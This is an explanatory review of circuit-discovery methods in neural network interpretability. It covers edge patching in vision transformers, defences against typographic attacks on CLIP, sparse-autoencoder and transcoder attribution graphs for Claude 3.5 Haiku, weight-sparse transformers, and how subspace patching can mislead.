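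The replacement value also affected the scores. For names in GPT-2, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 with activations from matched prompts, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. But the benchmark always evaluates circuits with matched prompts, which favours searches that use them too, so these scores are weak evidence about whether optimal ablation measures importance well.

The comparison leaves out running time, and many entries cover only the smaller models. The leaderboard remains open to new submissions.

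### One score for many prompts

The gradient methods average each edge's score over all the prompts in a data set and return a single circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens if the model handles some prompts differently from others. They mixed addition prompts with prompts that list which item is in which box (a key in D and a rose in C, for example), which the model completes by naming the item in one of the boxes. They used EAP-IG to search for one circuit in Llama-3.1. Each circuit kept 5% of the edges.

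| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on additions | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Additions | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores high on faithfulness for both tasks, but the score does not reveal that the circuit contains two mechanisms. Neither separate circuit works on the other's task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the one for additions and 55% only to the one for boxes.

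The same thing can happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example by asking about a different box, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Both circuits transferred in only 43 of 136 pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that item and 0.27 on the eighth.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, found similar differences without selecting a circuit. He kept the scores of all of the roughly 79,000 edges in Gemma-2 and compared their rankings across addition problems of different lengths. The rankings differed between problems with a longer first number and problems with a longer second number. The model's accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points between these two groups, even though the order of the numbers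 doesn't affect a sum.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. They score the edges separately for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and then search for a separate circuit for each group. The groups are only hypotheses about where the mechanisms differ, which the researchers test by running each group's circuit on the other groups' prompts.

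## Cat recognition again: edge circuits in vision transformers

Removing a unit from an image classifier can show that the network needs it to recognise cats, but not which later components use the unit's output. Most earlier work on vision had looked for circuits of neurons or channels. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for the connections between components, called edges, in vision transformers. Their method, Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), is a version of ACDC, the search that deletes edges one at a time, adapted for photographs. The classes they studied included "tabby cat".

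### Circuits of neurons and channels

A convolutional network computes each channel from the channels of the previous layer, applying a separate small grid of weights, called a kernel, to each one. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) looked for the fewest kernels that reproduce one channel's activations. They scored each kernel by its activations times the gradient of the channel's response, added up the scores over 2,000 images and kept the highest-scoring kernels. For one channel in AlexNet, 13 of the 12,864 preceding kernels were enough to closely reproduce its activations.

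Another channel responded both to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders. When Hamblin and colleagues kept only the kernels that mattered most for terriers, the channel stopped responding normally to cylinders, and the reverse was also true. The two circuits shared their first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers. When the researchers split the same images at random instead, both halves gave nearly the same circuit, so the channel seems to combine two separate computations.

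Recognizing a whole class takes more of the network than computing one such channel. In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) extended the method to AlexNet's 1,000 output classes. Their circuits kept about 91% of the network's accuracy but needed roughly half of its weights, and the circuits for most pairs of classes overlapped heavily.

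Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, linked neurons in successive layers by their "functional connectivity":

link strength = |earlier neuron's activation| × gradient of the later neuron's response

The algorithm picks a fixed number of neurons in each layer, then sweeps back and forth through the layers, reselecting the neurons with the strongest links until the selection stops changing. When run on 100 photographs of cars, it recovered every neuron in the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had found by examining the weights.

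To test whether such circuits affect the answer, the researchers made pictures of two objects each, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, and retrained the network to name the pair. Cutting the links between the first two layers of the "tabby" circuit lowered accuracy on pairs that included a tabby and slightly raised it on the others. After a similar cut to the "sports car" circuit, the network could still identify the loafer in pictures of a sports car and a loafer, but it had lost the information about the car and chose each of the pairs with a loafer about equally often.

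A single circuit per class merges everything that the class's photographs have in common. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) build several circuits for one photograph in *Granular Concept Circuits*. They start from neurons that respond unusually strongly to it, set each one to zero and record which neurons in the next layer then respond less. They link two neurons only if the pair also shares many of the images that activate each neuron most. A photograph of a scoreboard gave 17 circuits, including one for the sky, one for flags and one for a clock. Across four convolutional networks, zeroing the neurons in such circuits lowered the average logit by 8.6, compared with 2.4 for the same number of random neurons.

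These circuits can help explain a model's mistakes. ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as "soccer ball". Zeroing a circuit that responded to soccer balls greatly increased the logit for "schipperke".

If a neuron helps to recognise both cats and cars, zeroing it removes both contributions. An edge intervention can remove just one, provided the neuron contributes to the two tasks through different edges.

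### A photograph without the cat

An experimenter can corrupt a sentence by swapping one name for another, but a cat covers many patches of an image, and masking it in grey would cause missingness bias. Żukowska and colleagues instead pair each image with a copy in which software has removed the object and filled the gap with plausible background.

The pairs come from a dataset that Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, made for training classifiers. They produced each pair in four steps:

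1. A segmentation model receives a prompt with the class and a broader category, such as "a sorrel, a type of horse", and outlines the object. Prompts with still broader categories give up to three different outlines.
2. For each outline, an object-removal model deletes the object and fills the hole.
3. Six image classifiers label the cut-out object and the filled background separately. The preferred outline gives an object that they recognise and a background that they don't assign to the same class.
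4. The researchers discard any background that is at least 80% filled in, which removes about a tenth of them.

Removing the whole animal makes the inpainting model less likely to restore the cat, and the third step helps catch cases where it does. If the classifiers give one filled background a 60% probability of "tabby" and another 2%, the selection favours the second.

### Deleting edges

The graph's nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks. One of the two models, ViT-B, has the same layout as GPT-2 Small, so a graph as detailed as GPT-2 Small's would have about 32,000 edges. Żukowska and colleagues give all the heads in a layer a single shared input node, which reduces this to roughly 2,000. As a result, a circuit can show that a signal reaches the heads of layer 6, but not which of those heads uses it. Each edge also carries a component's output for all patches of the image together,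 so the circuit doesn't show where in the image the evidence is.

During the search, every node v receives the clean signal along edges in the circuit and the corrupted signal along all others:

input to v = sum over earlier nodes u of [ i × r_u(photo with cat) + (1 − i) × r_u(photo without cat) ]

Here r_u is what node u adds to the residual stream, and i is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. As in ACDC, u computes its clean output from its own patched input. Otherwise, only the edges that lead directly to the output would matter.

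Like ACDC, the search goes through the edges one by one. It deletes an edge if switching it to the corrupted signal lowers the logit difference for the target class by less than a threshold.

In an invented network, three heads write directly to the output, and the logit difference between "cat" and "dog" is the sum of their outputs. For a photograph of a cat on a sofa, this is 4.0 + 0.6 + 3.0 = 7.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the search goes as follows:

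| Head responds to | Output with cat | Output without cat | Logit difference after the switch | Fall | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | 4.0 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | Keep |
| Fur-like texture | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 0.2 | Delete |
| Sofa | 3.0 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 0 | Delete |

The resulting circuit has one edge and a logit difference of 7.4, almost the same as the full network's.

### How small and how stable the circuits are

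For each class, Żukowska and colleagues used 128 photographs that the model classified correctly. In ViT-B, the circuits Vi-CD found reached near-perfect accuracy on their class with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200 at most. EAP-IG, which estimates each edge's effect from averaged gradients, needed circuits about ten times as large for comparable accuracy. Plain EAP did little better than deleting edges at random. All the methods used the same simplified graph, so the difference doesn't come from the shared input nodes. But Vi-CD has to patch every edge at least once, which would be slow in much larger models.

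The search also needs a threshold for each class. Żukowska and colleagues chose thresholds that gave small circuits while preserving more than 80% of performance. The threshold for "tabby cat" in ViT-B was 0.0205. Across the 20 classes they list, thresholds ranged from 0.016 to 0.072.

All the test photographs show the target class, so a circuit that favoured "tabby cat" on any picture would still achieve high accuracy. Deleting edges that count against "tabby cat" could produce such a bias. As a partial check, Żukowska and colleagues merged the circuits for two classes and found that the merged circuit could classify photographs of both without further training.

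To measure stability, they repeated the search 20 times per class, each time with a different sample of 128 photographs. They defined the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in either circuit. This overlap was typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Two circuits of 200 edges each with an overlap of 0.7 share about 165 edges. Of the edges found for a class, 34.5% appeared in at least 90% of the runs. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable.

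Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy, with several partly overlapping circuits able to do the same job, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. The overlap rose steadily as they increased the sample from 8 photographs to 128, so some of the variation comes from the choice of photographs. The search can also magnify small differences, because each deletion can affect the results of later tests.

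The circuits still differ between classes, and related classes tend to have more similar circuits. In OpenCLIP, the other model in the study, the circuit for one breed of corgi shared many more edges with the circuit for another breed than with the circuit for revolvers. The revolver circuit was most similar to those for rifles.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) discard unstable components. For image classifiers, they draw 1,000 random subsets, each containing about 40% of the photographs, and run a circuit search on each subset. They keep a component only if the search selects it in more than 95% of subsets. These settings guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing or replacing any one photograph wouldn't change the decision to keep it.

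In ResNet-101, this raised the circuits' average accuracy on their own class from 83% to 95% and halved their size. For "digital watch", many of the discarded neurons responded to hands and wrists, which often appear in photographs of watches. However, the intact network's accuracy was only 78%. A circuit may be more accurate than the network on photographs of its own class just because it favours that class, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the circuit describes the network better.

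### Weakening the circuit for written words

Żukowska and colleagues also tested whether weakening a circuit changes the model's answers as expected. They used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions and classifies a photograph by comparing it with the name of each class. Such models are vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on a picture. When images had "orange" written on them in large letters, the model answered "orange" for 56.5% of them. With "cat", the figure was only 6.1%.

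To find the circuit behind the attack, the researchers treated a picture with the word as the clean input and the same picture without it as the corrupted one. They did this for 13 words that worked well as attacks. Then they weakened the circuit without deleting its edges. For each component that sends a signal along the circuit, they calculated the average direction v in which the added text shifts its output h. They removed some of that direction from the output:

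new output = h − α × max(c, 0) × v, where c = (h · v) / (v · v)

α sets how strongly the text direction is removed. If v is (1, 0), h is (3, 1) and α is 1, then c is 3 and the new output is (0, 1). An output of (−2, 1) stays the same because it points away from the text direction.

| Text on the picture | Attack success | Accuracy on pictures without text |
|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
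| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

For pictures with one large word, accuracy on the real object rose from 34.7% to 50.0%. The researchers report results at the strength that cuts attack success by about 90%, so the size of that cut is partly their choice. The small loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures is more informative, although the loss was larger for text along the border. The effect depends on which edges they weaken, since weakening an equal number of edges outside the circuit in the same way didn't reduce attack success until the model's general performance had badly deteriorated.

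The contrast was smaller in a test with captions. The researchers used a benchmark that inserts words for weapons into captions to measure how often the model matched a harmless photograph to an altered caption. Weakening the class circuits for guns lowered the rate from 11.7% to about 5%. Weakening random edges also lowered it, to about 9%, so part of the improvement came from disturbing the model in general.

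Neuron-level and head-level methods can also defend against typographic attacks. Rajaram and colleagues removed a circuit of text-detecting neurons from CLIP, which raised its accuracy from 3% to 87% on pictures of red and green traffic lights with the wrong colour written on them. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) ranked attention heads by how much of their attention went to patches with text, then switched off those whose removal helped. Accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points on attacked images and fell by less than 1 point on ordinary images. A successful defence is therefore evidence that a circuit contains the route for written words, but it doesn't show that edges were needed to find that route.

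The two transformer studies seem to locate this route in different layers. Hufe and colleagues found the relevant heads in the second half of the network, while Żukowska and colleagues blocked the attack by changing only early layers. The difference may come from which tokens they changed. Hufe and colleagues changed only the class token, an extra token that collects information from the patches for the final answer. Żukowska and colleagues changed the patches too, so they could remove information about the word before later heads copied it to the class token.

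### Recognising a cat by its sofa

The photographs with and without the cat have the same background. In the invented network, the sofa head outputs 3.0 for both, so switching its edge to the corrupted signal changes nothing and the search deletes the edge. The sofa head still contributes 3.0 to the circuit's logit difference, because the corrupted signal includes its output. If someone photographs the empty sofa, the network's logit difference is 3.4, so it still scores "cat" above "dog". Yet the circuit would suggest that the network recognises cats by their faces.

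Żukowska and colleagues present this as an advantage, since it directs the search towards the object. That is reasonable for finding which edges carry information about the animal, but it is a problem for explaining why the network answers "cat". Near-perfect accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the test also supplies the background. Nauen and colleagues' method of selecting the pairs may hide more such cases, because they preferred outlines that left a background the classifiers didn't assign to the class. This could favour an outline that removes both the cat and a cushion the classifiers associate with cats.

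Classifiers rely on backgrounds. Nauen and colleagues found that accuracy was lower when they pasted objects onto backgrounds from other classes than when they used backgrounds from the same class. Their software could also make the pair of pictures needed for the missing patching test, showing the same cat on a sofa and on a beach. In the invented network, the face head would output 4.0 for both pictures, while the sofa head's output would fall from 3.0 on the sofa to 0 on the beach. The search would therefore keep the sofa head's edge and delete the face head's.

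Researchers can also search for shortcuts without starting from paired images. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained a second network to imitate a vision transformer's MLP blocks using features that people can often name. They linked features according to the second network's weights and how often the features were active together, which can reveal an unsuspected link from a background feature to a class. To check the links, they replaced each of the ten features most strongly linked to a class with its average value. CLIP's accuracy over 50 classes fell from 60% to 22%, while replacing random features didn't lower it.

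## Claude 3.5 Haiku: circuits made of learned features

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The answer could come from reasoning in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. To tell which, researchers have to find out whether the model represents Texas and uses that representation to produce its answer. Attention heads and neurons are often poor units for this search, so Anthropic's researchers used units that a second network had learned.

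### One neuron, several concepts

A single head or neuron often serves unrelated purposes, like the image channel that responded to both terriers and metal cylinders. A common explanation is superposition. If a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, it has to spread each concept over several neurons, so each neuron contributes to several concepts.

In an invented example with two neurons, the concept "Texas" adds (0.6, 0.8) to their outputs for each unit of strength, and "capital" adds (0.8, −0.6). If a prompt activates "Texas" with strength 3 and "capital" with strength 4, the outputs are (1.8 + 3.2, 2.4 − 2.4) = (5, 0). The second neuron looks inactive, although both concepts affect it. Setting the first neuron to zero erases both concepts. To remove only "Texas", the experimenter has to subtract 3 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (3.2, −2.4).

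Nobody knows these directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained on another network's activations, tries to learn them by splitting each activation into parts:

activation = sum of (feature's strength × feature's direction) + constant + error

Training minimises the autoencoder's reconstruction error while penalising strong activity across many features. The autoencoder can have far more features than the activation has numbers, but only a few are active on any input. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

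### Patching features instead of heads

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used learned features as the nodes of a circuit in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of each layer. They also included the autoencoders' reconstruction errors as nodes, so the graph still contained everything in the original activations. For pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", they used gradients to estimate how much the choice between "is" and "are" would change if one feature took its value from the other prompt. They kept the nodes with the largest effects and tested the circuit by replacing all other nodes with their average values.

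In a circuit of features, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison favours features, because an error node counts as one node but can carry as much information as a whole activation. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the circuit's performance dropped severely. They also left the earliest layers out of the test, because features there respond to specific words that might not appear in new prompts.

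Features were useful for editing, though. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data it was 62% accurate. A person inspected the features in the classifier's circuit and switched off those unrelated to profession. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, and the share of its answers that matched gender fell from 87% to 54%.

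### Attribution graphs

Autoencoder features are hard to trace through an MLP block, because each is typically a combination of many neurons, and every neuron applies its own nonlinear function. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explored using transcoders to avoid this problem. A transcoder imitates the MLP block by predicting the block's output from its input, through a wider layer in which only a few features are active at once. Researchers can then follow connections between features without going through the original neurons.

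Anthropic's method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*, uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features. The method has six steps:

1. Replace the model's MLP blocks with transcoder features. The result is called a replacement model.
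2. Run the original model on one prompt. Add error nodes to the replacement model to correct its mistakes, and freeze its attention patterns and LayerNorm divisors at their values from this run.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the answer.
5. Label the remaining features and group those with similar roles.
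6. Suppress or swap groups of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

After step 2, the contributions to a feature add up, so the edge between two features is the earlier feature's activation times the weight between them. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 2.0 from "Texas", 1.2 from "say a capital" and −0.2 from an error node, for a total of 3.0. These features output their total input if it exceeds a threshold, here 1.5, and otherwise output 0. Without "Texas" the total is 1.0, so the output falls from 3.0 to 0, although the edge was only 2.0. An edge therefore gives the exact change in a feature's input but not always in its output.

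Pruning is necessary because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and convert each edge to a share of the total input to the node it feeds. In the example, "Texas" supplies 2.0 / 3.4 = 59% of the input to the "Austin" feature. If "Dallas" supplies half of the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" has a strength of 0.5 × 59% = 29%. A node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the answer. The default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and reduce the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

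### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the Dallas prompt in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the name of a capital. The Texas features and the capital-name features then both support features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to use both two-step reasoning and a memorised link.

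The researchers then suppressed groups of features in Haiku. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features directly, Haiku's answer was no longer a capital.

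To test the middle step, the researchers made a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". It had the same structure, with California features in place of the Texas ones. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features. Haiku output "Sacramento", the capital of California.

This is good evidence that the later steps use whichever state the model represents, since the prompt still mentioned only Dallas. It doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. The researchers chose how strongly to change the features, and suppressed some by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which can create internal states the model wouldn't normally produce. Some swaps needed larger changes, and in those cases the new features represented something other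 than a US state.

### Which steps test the model

Only the sixth step intervenes on Haiku. The edges describe exact effects within the replacement model. The error nodes make that model's output match Haiku's on the chosen prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way. Pruning and labelling only simplify the graph, although the researchers finalized their labels and groups before seeing the intervention results.

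The interventions also rely on some of the graph's assumptions. Because a feature writes to several layers, the researchers hold the MLP outputs at their altered values up to a chosen layer and let the model recompute only the later layers. Effects on features before the chosen layer therefore automatically agree with the graph's direct edges. The researchers also keep attention patterns frozen. They typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's answer the most important evidence, because the setup doesn't guarantee them in advance.

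Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more broadly and found that one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same change in the original and replacement models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. The graph is therefore less reliable for long chains of features than for single links.

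### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. One reason the graphs often fell short is that the transcoder is inaccurate. Its reconstruction error on Haiku was 21.7%. The graphs account for this error with error nodes, which have no inputs, so tracing stops at them. In the graph for a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes.

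Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also omits what determines where the model attends. After a sentence about Aunt Sally, Haiku completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the name came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to it. Earlier experiments on induction heads had explained this step. The circuit for "Mary" and "John" explains the attention but not what the MLP blocks do.

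Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. They often have to group features by hand to recover the concept they care about.

A graph covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general. A joint review by several research groups, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, makes this point. It also reports that other groups reproduced many of the original findings in models including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, but that error nodes often blocked the important circuits.

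Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Latent Assembly*, looked for reusable steps instead of features. One of their prompts listed people with their jobs and cities, and the model had to select a record and report one field. The researchers took the internal state after the model had selected Alice's record and put it into a run with a different table and question, where the model would normally have given Bob's city. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B always gave Alice's city from the new table, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 83% of the time, so the state specified which record to read, not the answer. The experiment is similar to swapping Texas for California, but it also shows that the step works with new data.

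### Circuits with missing steps

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce a model's activations perfectly and still describe the wrong circuit. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this with a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network takes four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each +1 or −1, and checks whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines them.

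The trained transcoder used eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the eight each detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is "true" and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. The transcoder was correct on all 16 possible inputs, but its circuit had one step, while the original network has two. The original network can no longer compute the answer if the second layer's only neuron is removed.

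The cause is the penalty on active features. Having an already active early feature write to more layers adds little to the penalty, whereas activating a new feature in a later layer adds more. Even when the penalty includes the size of a feature's output weights, writing equally strongly to four layers instead of one only doubles that size. The same bias may affect language models. In Gemma-2-2B, cross-layer transcoders attributed nearly all of the answer to features in the first two layers, while transcoders trained separately for each layer spread the attribution almost evenly across layers. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the model's true circuits.

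This bias hides middle steps, so it can't easily explain why the Dallas graph contains Texas. But it could make the shortcut from Dallas to Austin look more important than it is.

### Neurons reconsidered

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, dispute the claim that neurons make poor circuits. A neuron's activation is its value between an MLP block's two weight matrices. Earlier comparisons, including the one by Marks and colleagues, used the values after the second matrix, each of which mixes many neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, using neuron activations instead made circuits for subject-verb agreement about 100 times smaller.

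Scoring the neurons with relevance patching removed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features. A circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful, and removing those neurons nearly eliminated the behaviour. Neurons are part of the model, so these circuits need no error nodes.

Arora and colleagues also traced the Dallas question in a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. They found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as the features in Haiku. Changing the strength of five groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, but changing the "state" group didn't. For most of 50 questions about state capitals, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

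These results suggest that learned features aren't necessarily more faithful than neurons, at least for circuits of equal size on simple grammar tasks. They don't show which units are easier to understand, since Arora and colleagues still found too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their tracing method also freezes attention patterns, so like Anthropic's graphs, it doesn't explain how the model computes those patterns.

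### Training for small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed how the model is trained instead of searching for better units in an existing model. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

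They compared the sparse models with ordinary, dense transformers that predicted code equally well. For each of 20 simple tasks, they used learned masks to find the smallest circuit that reached a chosen level of performance, replacing every other part's activation with its average. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

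The circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, the same as one in 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close both brackets of a long nested list. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability.

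Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as dense models of similar capability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues haven't kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the approach to produce frontier models. As a partial alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the maps to apply that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark.

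*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that researchers can explain many of the remaining weights one at a time, which isn't true of dense models.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the smaller circuits on two of three language tasks, with weaker results on the third, but found that the search could produce misleading circuits. One real task, continuing a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name, took about 10 nodes. Drori then made up a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to have learned this task.

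In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many circuits gave it a probability near zero. These results are a criticism of the search, not of training with sparse weights. Drori replaced activations with zeros. Gao and colleagues used averages, so their circuits may be less affected.

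## Planted pathways: right answers by routes the model does not use

Drori's search found a circuit for a task the model had no reason to learn. A single patch can mislead similarly by producing the expected answer through a route the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. This happens most easily when the experimenter patches only part of an activation and lets an optimiser choose which part.

### Patching one direction

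A concept may correspond to a direction in an activation instead of a single neuron, as "Texas" did in the example with two neurons. To patch a direction, the experimenter changes how far the activation extends along it and leaves the rest alone:

patched activation = old activation + (new amount of v − old amount of v) × v

Here v is a unit vector, and the amount of v in an activation is the activation's dot product with v. The new amount comes from running the model on another input.

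Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a small network in which such a patch misleads. For an input x, its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

so the output equals x. Only unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 varies with the input, but the output ignores it. Unit 2 could change the output, but it is always 0. The table shows what happens when an experimenter patches values from a run on 5 into a run on 1, with each direction scaled to length 1.

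| Patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0) | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the direction (1, 1, 0) gives the same output as patching unit 3, but leaves unit 3 untouched. The two inputs differ by 4 in unit 1, and the patch splits this difference equally between units 1 and 2. Unit 2 becomes active for the first time, with a value of 2, which its weight doubles to 4. For any inputs x and x′, the hidden units become ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output is exactly x′, so testing more inputs wouldn't reveal the problem.

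Comparing the patch with a larger one might reveal that it works through a route the model does not use. If units 1 and 2 formed their own component, patching the whole component would set them to (5, 0) and leave the output at 1.

### Letting an optimiser choose the direction

Researchers rarely know the right direction in advance, so they often train one with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023:

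1. Choose a concept the model might represent, such as which of two names comes first, and collect pairs of inputs that differ in it.
2. Start with a random direction and patch it from one input of each pair into the other.
3. Compare the model's answer with the one it should give if the patch had changed the concept, and adjust the direction to bring the two closer. The model's own weights stay fixed.
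4. Repeat, then test the direction on new pairs.

The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of patched runs that give the predicted answer. DAS can also train several directions at once, which *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes as rotating the activation, swapping some of the rotated coordinates and rotating back. The training rewards only the right output, and in the three-unit network it rewards the direction (1, 1, 0) as much as unit 3. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that researchers nevertheless assume a good fit is sufficient evidence that the network implements the proposed algorithm.

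Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the task with "Mary" and "John". The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Mover heads that use their signal, but it seems to contribute little to the task. The researchers used pairs of prompts with the names in opposite orders to train one direction in this block's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. A fall of more than 100% in the table means the patched model preferred the wrong name on average.

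| Patched at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Trained MLP direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

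The disconnected part is the part that does not affect later computation. The MLP block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect on its output. For the residual stream, the researchers removed whatever does not affect the Name Mover heads' queries. The MLP direction depended heavily on its disconnected part, as the direction (1, 1, 0) depends on unit 1. Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly increased the model's preference for the right name.

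The researchers tested the directions on new names and sentence templates, so simple overfitting can't explain the result. They also found an even more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. A trained direction can therefore work in a block that has learned nothing about the task. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to exist in most MLP blocks between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

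This could also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing hadn't located them. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits with changes along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the changes had almost no effect.

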